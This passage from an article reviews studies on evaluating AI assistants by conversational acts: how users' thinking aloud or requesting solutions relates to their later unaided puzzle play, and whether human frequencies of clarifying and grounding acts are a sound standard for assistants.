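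One reason may be that the model didn't make good use of what it learned from asking. In the 14 conversations where someone signalled that they hadn't understood, the explanations that followed were about 15% easier to read when the topic was sleep and 14% easier when it was black holes, but 38% harder when it was Quarto. These averages are rough because there were so few conversations, but they show why an evaluator needs to know what the assistant did with the answers as well as how many checking questions it asked.

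Among people whose model had the longer instructions, those who gave more explanations understood slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.16), as did those whose model explained more (0.17). Explaining a topic may help people learn it, but people who already understand it are also better able to explain it. People took the comprehension test only after the conversation, so it is hard to separate these possibilities.

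### What users did, and how they played later

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* has stronger evidence about users' acts. In its two experiments, 139 people solved a Connect Four puzzle and 111 an Othello puzzle with help from GPT-5.5, then played similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best move each time to keep its accuracy as constant as possible. The labelling panel saw only the words of each message.

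In Connect Four, people who thought aloud in a larger share of their messages tended to play better later. The researchers then tested two acts in Othello, thinking aloud and asking for a solution. The table shows how the share of a player's messages containing each act correlated with their final disc count.

| Act | Score with the assistant | Later score alone |
|---|---|---|
| User thinks aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
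| User requests a solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| Assistant describes the board | – | +0.23 |
| Assistant names the best move | – | −0.24 |

Participants who asked for solutions tended to score better while the assistant was available and worse afterwards. An evaluator who looked only at the assisted round would take these requests as a good sign. One participant wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times, narrowly won the assisted round, and later averaged 24 of the 64 discs. Another never asked for a solution and lost the assisted round badly, but later averaged 36. The researchers chose these two participants as extreme examples of the pattern, so they aren't typical.

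Thinking aloud still correlated with later scores after the researchers adjusted for message length, so the correlation did not simply reflect how much people wrote. It also remained after they adjusted for players' self-rated skill, their first unaided move and their confidence in that move. But these last three measures barely predicted later scores even among 100 people who had no assistant, so adjusting for them rules out few other explanations. For example, people who pay close attention to the board might both think aloud more and learn more.

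On the later puzzles, people who had used the assistant held on average only 0.25 more discs than the group without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more than that group.

The researchers directly tested one causal question, whether a user's act changes the assistant's. They rewrote real messages, kept everything else the same, and collected new replies. Changing questions like "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" raised the share of replies that named the best move from 46% to 94%. Changing a question about the next move to one about the last move raised the share that described the board from 16% to 94%. Replies from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B changed in the same directions, though by different amounts.

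This is a problem when comparing two assistants by counting their acts. If one assistant's users mostly ask for solutions and the other's mostly think aloud, the assistants will behave differently even if they run on the same model.

Messages that share a label can also differ in content and in the replies they get. The panel applied the label "thinking aloud" to both "I'm thinking c8, is that any good?" and a question about why a move was illegal. The assistant usually named the best move in reply to messages like the first, but seldom did so for messages like the second. The study found no clear evidence that one kind of message was associated with better play later, but most participants sent too few of either kind to rule out a link.

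### Are human frequencies the right standard?

Most of these comparisons assume that an assistant should use each act about as often as people do, which ignores when the act is needed. Suppose 100 users each send a request, and 10 of the requests are ambiguous. A human assistant asks a clarifying question about those 10. One model asks about the same 10, while another asks about 10 of the clear requests and guesses what the ambiguous ones mean. All three clarify 10% of the time, but the second model's questions are useless.

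Kappa would distinguish the two models, since it is 1 for the first and −0.11 for the second. But like scores based on act transitions, it can penalise a sensible act because people chose a different one.

Acting more like a person can also have a drawback. *Is That Clear?* (2026) argues that answering an assistant's clarifying questions may make users feel better understood, and so less inclined to check its answer. Asking more of these questions would then look like an improvement even though users caught fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

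The best argument for comparing a model with human frequencies is that a large gap helps an evaluator decide where to look. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in the emotional support chats, and the ideal rate is unlikely to be zero. Shaikh and colleagues followed up the gap by reading 160 cases in which a person had used a grounding act and the model had not. In 44% the missing act was an acknowledgement that would have shown empathy, and in 27% a follow-up question that would have gathered more information. A designer can decide whether such omissions matter for a particular product, but not from the frequencies alone.

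Human frequencies are also a reasonable standard when the purpose is imitation, as with the simulated users that developers sometimes use to test assistants. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) sorts users' turns into ten acts, such as reporting a bug or telling the agent to proceed, and gives the labelling model up to eight preceding turns. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares short sequences of acts as well as single ones. It replaces one real user turn at a time with a simulated one and measures how often this produces a sequence that never occurs in the human data. A simulator that complains as often as real users, but always before the assistant has done anything, would do badly on this measure.

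For an assistant, an evaluator can instead judge an act by what happens next. Zhang and colleagues did this for clarifying questions. If someone asks about "football", a model could guess which sport they mean or ask. Simulated users with different meanings in mind each answer the model's question, and the question gets credit for every user who then receives the right answer. If asking and answering directly score the same, the direct answer is preferred, so the model has no incentive to ask unnecessarily.

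They used these judgements to train three small models and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, some of them ambiguous. Compared with training on ratings of single replies, the method improved the F1 of the answers by 4 to 5% and made the models about 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. It works well for factual questions because the right answers are known in advance. Applying it to emotional support would require another way to tell whether the question had helped. Real users, unlike the simulated ones, may also give up when an assistant answers them with a question.
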